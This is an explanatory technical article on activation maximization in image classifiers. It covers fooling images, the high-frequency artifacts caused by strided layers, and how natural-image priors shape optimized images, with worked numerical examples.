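# Activation maximization with and without natural-image priors

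## Searching for the image a network responds to most

Activation maximization is a method for studying a trained neural network by searching for the input, usually an image, that makes a chosen part of the network respond most strongly. The network's weights stay fixed during the search. Researchers treat the resulting image as a clue to what that part detects, and call this feature visualization.

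In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents activation maximization as a counterpart of that experiment for artificial neurons. Unlike Hubel and Wiesel, the experimenter can inspect every connection in the network, so a computer can calculate how to change each pixel of an image to increase the response.

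The resulting images depend heavily on the constraints on the search. An unconstrained search usually ends in something like coloured static, which people cannot recognize but the network may assign to a class with near certainty. On the same network, a search that favours photograph-like images produces recognizable dog faces, cups or fur. It is not obvious why the constraint matters so much, or how much we can still learn about the network from an image when the search has expectations about photographs built into it.

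### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function. Its input is the list of numbers that make up an image, and its output is one number for each class in its vocabulary. Slides from Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, work through a tiny case: an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes, cat, dog and ship. For each class the classifier has four weights and a constant, the bias. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the cat bias is 1.1, so the cat score is

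0.2·56 − 0.5·231 + 0.1·24 + 2.0·2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The same sum with the other weights gives 437.9 for dog and 60.75 for ship (the slide prints 61.95, which leaves out the ship bias of −1.2). The classifier outputs dog because it has the highest score.

These raw scores are the logits, and they can take any value. To turn them into probabilities, a classifier applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

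P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j),

where S_c is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Researchers who report that a network labels an image "with 99.99% confidence" mean this number. It depends only on the differences between scores, so it measures the lead of one class over the others on the list. It does not measure how much the image resembles the examples of that class in the training data.

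The networks in this literature have many layers between the pixels and the scores. Much of the early work used AlexNet, a 2012 network with 60 million parameters (weights and biases), trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) used a near copy of it, which takes images of 227 × 227 pixels with three colour values each, so each input is 154,587 numbers. The earlier layers are convolutional, meaning that each applies a set of small filters at every position of the image and records how strongly each filter matches there. The results for one filter form a channel, a grid that keeps the spatial layout of the image. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 × 13 entries, and each of the 43,264 entries is a neuron.

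Channels can respond to things that have no label in the training data. Channel 151 of that layer responds to the faces of humans, lions and cats, though ImageNet has no face class. Yosinski and his coauthors attribute this to faces being useful partial information for the final classification. Such findings are the reason to look inside a network, since the list of classes would not reveal them.

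A unit is whatever part of the network the experimenter picks as the target of the search. It can be a neuron, a channel, a class logit, or a direction, which is a fixed combination of many neurons' responses. The unit's response to an image x is its activation, a(x).

### The gradient with respect to the input

A gradient gives, for each number that one could change, the rate at which some result rises or falls with that number. In training, the numbers are the weights and the result is the network's error on the training images. The back-propagation algorithm computes all these rates in one pass backwards through the layers. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, leaving the images unchanged.

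Activation maximization holds the weights fixed and changes the image instead. Back-propagation continues past the first layer to the image, giving a slope for each pixel value. In the four-pixel classifier, the slope of the cat score with respect to each pixel is that pixel's cat weight. Adding ten times the weight to each pixel changes the values from 56, 231, 24 and 2 to 58, 226, 25 and 22, and raises the cat score from −96.8 to −53.8. The weights alone determine the direction of the step, which uses no picture of a cat. Because the classifier is linear, the slopes are the same for every image, and the score would rise with every further step. In a deep network the slopes depend on the current image, so the program has to recompute them at each step.

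Soon after back-propagation became popular, Williams used it in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error* (1986) to adjust the inputs of a small network, with its weights fixed, until the output matched a chosen pattern. He ran a simplified text-to-speech network backwards in an attempt to spell words from their sounds.

### The search, step by step

In symbols, the search looks for

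x* = arg max a(x),

the image x for which a(x) is largest. The usual procedure is gradient ascent:

1. Fill an image x with random pixel values.
2. Run x through the network and read off a(x).
3. Compute the gradient ∇a(x) by back-propagation.
4. Replace x by x + η ∇a(x), where η is a step size that the experimenter sets by trial.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the activation passes a chosen threshold, when it hardly rises any more, or after a fixed number of rounds.

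The final x is the optimized image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) still uses this update, with 1,000 rounds per image, on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A vision transformer is a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others.

The formula defines the image the network responds to most, but gradient ascent finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. Details of the procedure that do not appear in the formula, such as the random starting point and the step size, can therefore affect the resulting image.

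To picture a whole class, one can maximize either its logit or its softmax probability. The probability can rise even when the logit doesn't, because it also depends on the other classes' scores. Suppose three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which gives the leading class a softmax probability of 67%. If a change to the image lowers the other two scores to −3 and −4, that probability rises to 99%. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose logits for this reason, and found the images from probabilities less clear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), also got better pictures from logits but were less sure why, suggesting that it may be harder to optimize through the softmax. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey that an image that maximizes the logit for hartebeest, an antelope, is likely to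 excite the output for impala just as much. Maximizing the probability instead requires the image to contain what distinguishes the two animals.

### Origin and purpose

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named this search activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a technical report from the University of Montreal. The first layer of a network is easy to inspect because each of its weights belongs to a pixel, so the weights can be displayed as a picture. For networks trained on photographs, these pictures often show edges. Weights in deeper layers connect to other units, so they can't be displayed this way. Researchers could compare deep networks by their error rates but knew little about how the higher layers differed, and Erhan and colleagues wanted a way to inspect those layers.

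One option was to search a collection of images and keep those that excite a unit most. Erhan and his coauthors objected that it is unclear how many images to keep or how to combine them, and that a whole image does not show which of its parts caused the response. They therefore dropped the restriction to existing images and used optimization to find an image that excites the unit most. After each step, they rescaled the image so that its norm, the overall size of its pixel values, matched the dataset average. Without some such constraint, the search has no end point for a linear unit, as with the cat score. When the norm is fixed, the result for a first-layer unit is a pattern proportional to the unit's own weights, so the method reproduces the existing pictures of first-layer weights and extends them to deeper layers.

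The team tested two kinds of network, both trained without labels on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. For each unit they started from nine different random images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a third-layer unit isn't guaranteed to have a single maximum. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units, and most patterns strongly excited only their own unit. Some third-layer units in the digit networks produced shapes like incomplete digits, while deeper units in the networks trained on natural patches produced gratings and corners. The team judged by eye that these pictures were informative, and acknowledged that they had no objective measure for comparing methods.

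For patches of 20 × 20 pixels, searches from different starting points no longer agreed. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked because the data were simple, and they hoped that convolutional networks would make it usable on large images. That was a large extrapolation, because an AlexNet input has almost 200 times as many values as one of their digits.

### One search, two kinds of picture

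Simonyan and colleagues extended the method to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs. Because of the labels, they knew which class each output unit represented and could generate an image for any of the 1,000 classes. They maximized the class's logit with a penalty on large pixel values, starting from a blank image. The resulting images showed several aspects of a class at once, and dog faces, fox ears and cup handles are visible in them.

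A year later, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) followed nearly the same procedure but wanted to know how confident a network could become about an image that means nothing to a person. They maximized the softmax probability on a version of AlexNet, left out the penalty, and stopped when the confidence reached 99.99%. The images were mostly unrecognizable, and they called such pictures fooling images.

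The choice between logit and probability may account for some of the contrast, but when the same team put a penalty on pixel values back into their search, the pictures became more recognizable and the average confidence was still 98.591%. The network assigns almost the same confidence to an image with a visible dog's face as to one with nothing a person could name, so a search that follows only the network's response can end at either.

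A natural-image prior is anything in the search that steers it towards images resembling photographs. In statistics, a prior is what one takes to be likely before looking at the evidence. Here the evidence is the network's response, and the prior is an expectation about images, for example that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours and that extreme values are rare. The penalty on large pixel values is a weak prior. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a Google blog post that made such pictures widely known, gives the example of a banana. Starting from random noise and adjusting the image towards the class "banana" does not work very well by itself, but it does work if the image must also have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels.

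Searches on newer networks and for newer targets still need constraints on the image. Zhu and Cangelosi report that optimizing pixels directly often produces noisy, fine-grained artifacts. *Probing the Probes* (2025) targets directions in activation space that correspond to concepts such as car or cat. Without constraints, this search often produces artifacts like those in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to change a network's answer. *SALVE* (2025) applies the search to features that a second, smaller model has extracted from a network's activations, and it also adds penalties and random transformations of the image.

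A prior adds information from outside the unit under study, so the content of a recognizable picture could come from the prior or from the network. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells from a network, the pictures included muscular arms. Their prior was a rule that neighbouring pixels should be correlated, which contains nothing about dumbbells or arms. The arms therefore fairly clearly came from the network, perhaps because its training images never showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. That inference would fail with a prior learned from a large collection of photographs, because such a prior could supply the arms itself.

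## Searching without a prior: how fooling images arise

Nguyen and colleagues hoped that a search guided only by a classifier's confidence would produce recognizable pictures of the classes. They tried evolution on individual pixels, evolution on a pattern generator, and gradient ascent, but all three mostly produced images that people could not recognize. The searches differ in how they represent an image and in whether they use the gradient, so comparing them helps to separate the causes of fooling images.

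The team used two networks. The first, the version of AlexNet that comes with the Caffe software package, gives a wrong top answer on 42.6% of ImageNet test photographs. The second, LeNet, is a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with an error rate of 0.94%.

### Evolving images pixel by pixel

An evolutionary algorithm improves a set of candidates through random changes and selection. It needs only the network's outputs and never computes a gradient. The version that Nguyen and his coauthors used, MAP-Elites, keeps one image for each class, the best found so far. Each round has three steps:

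1. Pick one of the stored images at random and alter it at random.
2. Run the altered image through the network and read off the confidence for every class.
3. For each class where the altered image beats the stored one, store the altered image instead.

An image that started out as the best candidate for one class can therefore become the ancestor of the best image for another.

In the direct encoding, the algorithm stores and alters the pixel values themselves. For ImageNet, an image has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 values, all random at the start. Each value initially has a 10% chance of changing per generation, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. The values change independently of one another, so the search does not favour images that look like photographs.

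On LeNet, the search took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that the network labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and his coauthors suspected that 60,000 training digits were too few, and that a network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs would be harder to fool. The median confidence on AlexNet seemed to support this at first, at 21.59% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations. But for 45 classes, the search reached 99% or more with images that still looked like static.

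The median was low because the 2014 search was too short. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) rebuilt the experiment in *SPOOF* and got a similar median, 25.89%, with the original settings, which allow an average of 8,000 test images per class. When they raised the allowance to 50,000 images per class, the median on AlexNet rose to 99.91%. AlexNet therefore does assign near certainty to static for most classes.

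### Evolving regular patterns

The second encoding, a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), produces images with structure. A CPPN is a small network that takes a pixel's x and y position and returns its colour, and the program runs it once for each pixel to draw an image. Each node applies a simple function, such as a sine, a sigmoid or a Gaussian, that shapes the whole picture. Passing x through a Gaussian makes the left half mirror the right, and passing y through a sine repeats the pattern from top to bottom. Evolution changes the network's nodes, connections and weights. It starts without hidden nodes and adds them over time, so simple images come first.

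Nguyen and his coauthors had reason to expect recognizable pictures from this encoding. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred CPPN images by selecting the ones they liked, and some of the results were pictures of nameable things. When the team ran some of these pictures through AlexNet, the network's top label was often related to the name the breeder had given, so the encoding can produce pictures that people and the network label similarly.

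When images were selected by the network's confidence instead of by human visitors, they were regular but mostly unrecognizable. After 5,000 generations, a quarter as many as the direct encoding had, AlexNet's median confidence in the CPPN images was 88.11%. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. The typical CPPN image therefore scored about as high as a real photograph that the network classified correctly.

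Many of the images contain some feature of their class, which people can often pick out once they know the label. The starfish image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the baseball image has red stitching on white, and the remote control image has a grid of buttons. Within a run, related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, often got similar images, but different runs produced different images for the same classes. Evidently many different images can produce high confidence for one class, and the search can reach it using only features that distinguish that class from the others, without adding the rest of the object.

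Many of the images repeat one element. CPPNs tend to repeat patterns anyway, so the repetition might have had nothing to do with the classifier. To check, Nguyen and his coauthors removed some of the copies by hand and measured the confidence again. In many images it dropped slightly, so the extra copies had been adding to the network's confidence. They concluded that such networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects, since a network that had learned the structure should be less confident in an image with many pairs of fox ears. But the drops were small, so the remaining copies accounted for most of the confidence, and the test doesn't measure how much global structure the network uses on photographs. It does show that implausible repetition lowers the network's confidence little, if at all.

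CPPN images also show that regularity alone is too weak a prior. They have symmetry, repetition and smooth areas of colour, as many photographs do, yet a search restricted to them found fooling images faster on AlexNet than a search over static. A constraint that removes only noise would not exclude these patterns. The encoding can describe recognizable pictures, but it does not favour them over the much larger number of regular patterns that contain the right features, such as buttons or stitching.

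### Other networks and retraining

Some fooling images also fool other networks, so not all of them exploit accidents of one network's weights. Nguyen and his coauthors tested this by evolving CPPN images on one network and showing them to another. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images. Agreement was lower between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design. AlexNet agreed on 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet agreed on 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

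High confidence carried over between networks much less often than the label did. Only 6.1% of the images received at least 99% confidence from both copies of AlexNet, and when the copies agreed on the label, the one on which the image had evolved was more confident in 96.6% of cases. A fooling image therefore seems to contain both features that several networks associate with the class and details fitted to one network. Requiring high confidence from several networks slows the search but doesn't stop it. When the team scored images by the average confidence of three networks, evolution still found images above 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes within 4,000 generations.

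Nguyen et al. (2015) also tried to make networks harder to fool by retraining them. They added a class for fooling images to the training data, trained a new network on the enlarged set, and ran the search again. On MNIST they repeated this 15 times, and the search still fooled the last network with a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

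The ImageNet result probably shows less protection against fooling images than it seems to. The new network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images into the fooling class, although it had never been trained on images like them. It had learned what CPPN images look like in general. The team suggested that this is easier on ImageNet because CPPN images differ more from photographs than from handwritten digits. This kind of defence covers one style of image and may not work on others.

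### Logits, probabilities and the gradient

All of these searches maximized the softmax probability. In the earlier example with class scores of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the two rival scores by 5 raised the first class's probability from 0.665 to 0.997. Raising the first score by 5 instead gives the same probability. An image with more evidence for the target can therefore have the same probability as one with less evidence for everything else.

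The gradient shows how the search divides its effort between the two routes. For the first class,

∇P₁ = P₁(1 − P₁)∇S₁ − P₁P₂∇S₂ − P₁P₃∇S₃,

which for these scores is 0.223∇S₁ − 0.163∇S₂ − 0.060∇S₃. The weight on raising the target's score equals the combined weight on lowering the others. A search on the logit follows ∇S₁ alone.

Competition between classes may also explain why the CPPN images reached lower confidence for cats and dogs, which ImageNet splits into many breeds, than for most other classes. To score high as a Japanese spaniel, an image has to score low as a Blenheim spaniel, and evolution may have had trouble finding features that separate the two. Nguyen and his coauthors also suggested that the network was trained on so many cat and dog images that it overfitted less on those classes. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

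The formula also shows why the softmax probability might be hard to maximize by gradient ascent. The slope is very small at both ends of the search. The factor P₁(1 − P₁) is about 0.001 at the start, when 1,000 classes are roughly tied, and about 0.0001 at a confidence of 99.99%. Maximizing the logarithm of the probability removes the problem at the start, because the factor on ∇S₁ becomes 1 − P₁. *Feature Visualization* reports that this did not seem to work better than maximizing the raw probability. That is evidence against small slopes as the reason why probabilities give poorer pictures than logits, and it strengthens the standard explanation, the suppression of other classes.

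Nguyen and his coauthors ran a third kind of search, the gradient ascent to 99.99% confidence described earlier. It started from the average ImageNet image plus a little random noise, and its results looked different from both kinds of evolved image. Different noise led to different final images, so each is one of many local maxima.

One reason gradient ascent reaches high confidence so easily is that it can change many values at once. If all 999 rival classes are tied, a confidence of 99.99% needs a lead of about 16 points in the logits. An AlexNet input has 154,587 values, each with 256 possible levels. Suppose that moving a value by one level in the right direction widened the lead by only 0.0001 on average. Moving all of them by one level would then widen it by about 15.5, enough for 99.98% confidence, and no person would notice the change. The 0.0001 figure is invented, and the calculation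 assumes that the network behaves linearly over such a small step. Nguyen and his coauthors also cite local linearity and the very large number of inputs as a source of large regions of high confidence far from any photograph. Their main explanation is that a classifier learns only to separate classes, not what images in general look like.

The softmax cannot be the whole explanation, however. *Probing the Probes* maximized the match to a direction inside the network, without using class probabilities, and still produced artifacts like those of adversarial examples. Switching from probabilities to logits may make a class easier to recognize, but Olah and his coauthors got noise even when they optimized for neurons in hidden layers, which have no rival classes to suppress.

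### Where the high-frequency patterns come from

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. A clear sky has only low frequencies, and a checkerboard of single pixels has the highest a pixel grid can hold. Most of the variation in photographs is at low frequencies, while images from an unconstrained gradient search are full of high frequencies. Olah and his coauthors found that tuning the step size did not remove this noise. If the search ran long enough, some of what the neuron detects tended to appear, but high-frequency patterns still dominated the image.

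They did not claim to understand these patterns fully, but they traced an important part of the cause to the layers that shrink the image inside the network. Many convolutional networks do this with a stride of 2, moving the filter two pixels at a time instead of one, so different pixels meet different weights of the filter. Back-propagation uses those weights to compute the slope for each pixel, so neighbouring pixels get different slopes even when the image around them is uniform.

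*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with a 16 × 16 image of ones and a 2 × 2 filter whose weights are 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. With a stride of 2, the filter covers the image in separate 2 × 2 blocks, so the bottom-right pixel of each block is multiplied only by −1. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 for that pixel and 1 for the other three.

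A gradient step of size 0.1 raises three pixels in each block to 1.1 and lowers the fourth to 0.9. The filter's output for each block rises from 2 to 2.4, and the uniform image gains a fine grid. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights in turn, so its slope would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. The step would then brighten the interior evenly, without a grid.

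Larger filters soften the effect without removing it. When a 3 × 3 filter moves two pixels at a time, some pixels are multiplied by four of its weights, some by two and some by only one, so the gradient still varies with a period of two pixels. Some widely used networks contain the opposite extreme, a 1 × 1 filter with a stride of 2. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that such a layer uses only a quarter of its input positions, in a fixed grid, and the other three quarters receive no gradient through it. The same mechanism affects networks that generate images, because many of them have upsampling layers that perform the same operation as the backward pass of a strided convolution. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* documents the resulting patterns in the output of a large fraction of such models.

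Max-pooling, another way of shrinking the grid, keeps only the largest value in each small block. If a block contains 3, 7, 2 and 5, the output is 7, and the whole gradient goes to the position of the 7. Average pooling gives each position a quarter of the gradient, so the gradient is much smoother.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the effect in full-sized networks. They studied heat maps that mark which pixels influenced a classification, and traced the noise in these maps to the gradient. In ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, the share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each layer that shrinks the grid. A copy with random weights showed much the same pattern, so training had not caused it. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the high frequencies, though some remained, perhaps because of strided convolutions.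 In VGG16, an older convolutional network, pooling with a stride of 1 also reduced them.

These results come from gradients computed on photographs, whereas an optimized image accumulates hundreds of gradients computed on images unlike any photograph. They still show that a network's design, apart from anything it has learned, pushes a gradient search towards fine grids.

The evidence is mixed on whether the network also responds strongly to the finished patterns. Muzellec and her coauthors filtered the high frequencies out of the gradient and found that it predicted changes in the network's output almost as well as before. This suggests that much of the fine pattern in the gradient is a by-product with little influence on the response. However, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, small changes at middle and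 high frequencies altered the internal representation of an image a lot, while similar changes confined to low frequencies altered it only a little. CLIP therefore does respond to the kind of fine patterns that such a search adds.

Checkerboard gradients cannot account for fooling images in general. The evolutionary searches found fooling images, including smooth ones with little fine detail, without computing any gradients. The shrinking layers help explain why gradient ascent produces a particular kind of noise, but not why the network gives high confidence to so many images that mean nothing to people.

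### Fooling images on newer networks

The 2014 results came from networks that researchers no longer consider strong, so Gupta and colleagues repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also added a simpler search of their own, SPOOF. It starts from a black image, sets one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel to a random number, and keeps the change only if the confidence for the target class rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each heading includes the average number of images the search tested per class.

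| Network | CPPN, 2,000 | CPPN, 50,000 | Direct, 8,000 | Direct, 50,000 | SPOOF, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.15% | 25.89% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 81.82% | 28.67% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 92.41% | 95.08% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

ResNet-50 resists both of the older searches better than AlexNet does once the searches run long enough. The transformer, ViT-B/16, is the easiest of the three to fool with noise. Within the original limit of 8,000 images, its median is 95.08%, compared with less than 30% for the two convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 has no max-pooling, and it strides only once, when it cuts the image into patches. Removing the layers that put checkerboards into the gradient therefore does not protect a network against noise.

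On average, only 1.25% to 3.62% of the pixels in SPOOF's final images differ from black, so the network assigns almost full confidence to a nearly black image. The medians don't show all of the variation in confidence. SPOOF's mean confidence was 99.41% on ViT-B/16 but only 75.42% on AlexNet, where the search failed to reach high confidence for some classes.

Gupta and his coauthors also repeated the retraining test, adding 12,000 fooling images as an extra class. Retraining nearly stopped the direct encoding on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%, but it had little effect in most other cases. CPPN images still reached a median of 83.97% on the retrained AlexNet, compared with the 11.7% that Nguyen and his coauthors had measured after retraining theirs. The difference may come from the procedure, since Gupta's team retrained only the last layer, whereas Nguyen's team trained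 on the enlarged dataset for 450,000 steps. When allowed more images, 150,000 per class, SPOOF got above 97% on all three retrained networks.

These classifiers all date from 2020 or earlier and learned from labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. CLIP learned from images paired with text and has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a caption into another embedding of the same length. A search can then maximize the similarity between the image's embedding and that of a chosen caption.

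Without a prior, this search tends to produce noise-like or uninterpretable images. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimized pixels directly on CLIP vision transformers and got noise-like patterns. The embedding has 512 numbers and the image has 150,528, so many images must share nearly the same embedding, including both recognizable pictures and noise. With the same objective, they got recognizable pictures after changing how the search represents the image. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports uninterpretable images from ordinary CLIP encoders, even with a limit on how far the search could move from a grey starting image. In *FoCLIP* (2025), which is about fooling CLIP-based scores of how well an image fits a caption, plain gradient descent also produced noise-like artifacts.

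## What a prior adds, stated as probability

When two images excite a unit equally, such as a recognizable picture and a patch of noise, a prior ranks one above the other. Expressing the prior as a probability distribution makes this ranking exact, so one can calculate which images a given regularizer favours and how much activation is lost by favouring them.

### Every regularizer implies a belief about images

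Let s(x) be the score that the search maximizes, such as the activation a(x) or the logarithm of a class probability. With a regularizer R(x) and a weight λ, the search looks for the image with the largest value of

s(x) − λR(x).

Raising e to the power of each value keeps the order, so the same image has the largest value of exp(s(x) − λR(x)). Dividing by the total over all images, Z, gives a probability density,

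π(x) = exp(s(x) − λR(x)) / Z,

and because Z is the same for every image, the division doesn't change the winner. The optimized image is therefore the mode of π, its most probable point. The density is also a product of two factors. The first, exp(s(x)), comes from the network, and the second, exp(−λR(x)), does not involve the network at all. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove this result and treat the second factor as a stand-in for the distribution of natural images.

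When s(x) is the logarithm of a class probability, the product is Bayes' rule. Nguyen and colleagues write it in their 2019 survey as p(x, y) = p(x)p(y|x), the density of the image times the probability of the label given the image. Plug-and-play generative networks start from the same equation. For a logit or a hidden neuron, exp(s(x)) is not a probability, but it enters the product in the same way.

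Samples from the distribution proportional to exp(−λR(x)) show what a regularizer R assumes about images. If R is the sum of squared pixel values, this distribution is a Gaussian in which every pixel varies independently around zero with variance 1/(2λ), so the samples are random noise. This prior is weak because it penalizes extreme values but otherwise treats noise as typical. If R is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, the samples are soft, cloudy patches. A search with no regularizer also has a prior, under which all images within the pixel range are equally likely, and almost all of those images are noise.

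The experimenter may not hold the belief that a penalty implies. A smoothness penalty is zero for a blank image and positive for every other image, so it implies that a blank image is the most probable photograph, which nobody who uses the penalty believes.

### An image of two numbers

An image with only two coordinates shows what the prior changes. The first is coarse, like the overall brightness of a region, and has variance 100 across natural images. The second is fine, like the contrast of a pixel-sized grid, and has variance 1. Both have mean zero and vary independently. The unit computes w·x with w = (1, 3), so it is three times as sensitive to the fine coordinate as to the coarse one.

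The gradient of w·x is w everywhere, so the bare search moves along (1, 3). For the search with a prior, take the matching Gaussian, whose penalty is

½xᵀΣ⁻¹x = ½(x₁²/100 + x₂²),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, here just the two variances. Setting the slopes of w·x minus this penalty to zero gives 1 − x₁/100 = 0 and 3 − x₂ = 0, so the optimum is Σw = (100, 3). The table compares the two results after scaling both to length 1.

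| Search | Direction | Image at length 1 | Activation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a prior | (1, 3) | (0.316, 0.949) | 3.16 | 0.45 |
| With the Gaussian prior | (100, 3) | (0.9996, 0.030) | 1.09 | 0.0054 |

At equal length, the prior lowers the activation by about two thirds and the penalty by a factor of about 83. If the activation is instead fixed at 100, the bare direction gives the image (10, 30), whose fine coordinate lies 30 standard deviations from its mean, and the penalty is 450.5. The prior's direction gives (91.7, 2.75), which has a penalty of 45.9 but is almost three times as long. Realism therefore reduces the activation only when something limits the size of the image, as the range of pixel values does in practice.

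Without the prior, the result is the change to the pixels that raises the activation fastest, while the result with the prior describes what usually accompanies a high activation in natural images. The activation's variance across those images is 1·100 + 9·1 = 109, and the coarse coordinate contributes 92% of it, even though the unit weights that coordinate less. For a Gaussian, Σw is proportional to the average of all images that produce a given activation.

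This makes the picture easy to misread. If the weights were (0.1, 3), the optimum would be (10, 3), and a viewer would mostly see the coarse pattern, even though the coarse part would contribute only 0.1·10 = 1 to the activation and the fine part would contribute 3·3 = 9.

Correlation between coordinates goes further, because it can add things to the picture that the unit ignores. If both coordinates had variance 1 and covariance 0.8, a unit with weights (0, 1) would have its optimum at (0.8, 1), even though it does not respond to the first coordinate. A learned prior could add the dumbbell's arms in this way. A penalty on squared pixel values cannot, because its Σ gives every pixel the same variance and has no correlations. For a linear unit, the optimum therefore still points along w, as Erhan and colleagues found when they fixed the norm.

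### The distribution closest to natural images

A single optimized image is one answer to the question of what a unit responds to. Another is a whole distribution of images that excite the unit while otherwise resembling photographs. Zhou and colleagues set this up as an optimization problem. Let p be the density of natural images. Among all distributions q whose mean activation is at least m, find the one closest to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

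KL(q‖p) = the average, over images drawn from q, of log(q(x)/p(x)),

which is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise.

The solution is the tilted distribution,

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) is the average of exp(βs(x)) over natural images. It takes the natural images and gives more weight to those with high activation. With β = 0.5, an image that scores 2 points higher than another gains a factor of e, about 2.7, in relative weight.

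To see why no other distribution does better, take any candidate q and compare it with q_β. Substituting the formula for q_β into the definition gives

KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β·E_q[s] + log Z(β),

where E_q[s] is the mean activation under q. The left side cannot be negative, and E_q[s] is at least m, so

KL(q‖p) ≥ βm − log Z(β).

The tilted distribution reaches this lower bound exactly when its mean activation is m. Any other distribution that meets the requirement is farther from p.

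The target m determines β. The mean activation of q_β rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of s under q_β, so a one-dimensional search finds the value that gives m. If natural images already average m or more, β is zero and the answer is p itself. In the two-number example, the tilted distribution is a Gaussian with mean βΣw and the same variances as before, so individual images vary around their average as much as photographs do. With β = 0.3, the average image is (30, 0.9) and the mean activation is 32.7, about three standard deviations above its mean of zero under p.

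### The most probable image is not a typical one

The mode of q_β is the image that maximizes log p(x) + βs(x). Dividing this expression by β gives the regularized objective with R(x) = −log p(x) and λ = 1/β. A search with a perfect natural-image prior would thus return the most probable image under the tilted distribution.

For objects with many coordinates, the most probable one can be unlike almost all those drawn at random. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, since every tail lowers the probability. In practice, nearly every run of 1,000 tosses has about 600 heads. Each sequence with about 600 heads is much less probable than all heads, but there are so many of them that together they have almost all the probability.

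The same happens with a Gaussian whose coordinates each have variance 1. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 coordinates. Each coordinate's squared deviation from the mode averages 1, so the squared distance from the mode averages 150,528 and the distance is about 388 times one coordinate's standard deviation. This distance varies from draw to draw by only about 0.7. *StressDream* (2026) calls this a thin shell, and *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) illustrates it with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density although no sample resembles it. A bound from Zhou and colleagues puts the chance of a sample landing within half the usual distance of the mode below e^−21,168 for 150,528 coordinates.

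The mode of a tilted Gaussian is the unit's preferred pattern, with everything unrelated to the unit left blank because blank is the most probable value. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such images are neither representative of the feature nor easy for people to interpret, but their proof supports only the claim that they are unrepresentative. In the Gaussian case the mode is also the average of the distribution, which shows what the samples have in common without the incidental detail. A person trying to name the pattern might well prefer it to a typical sample.

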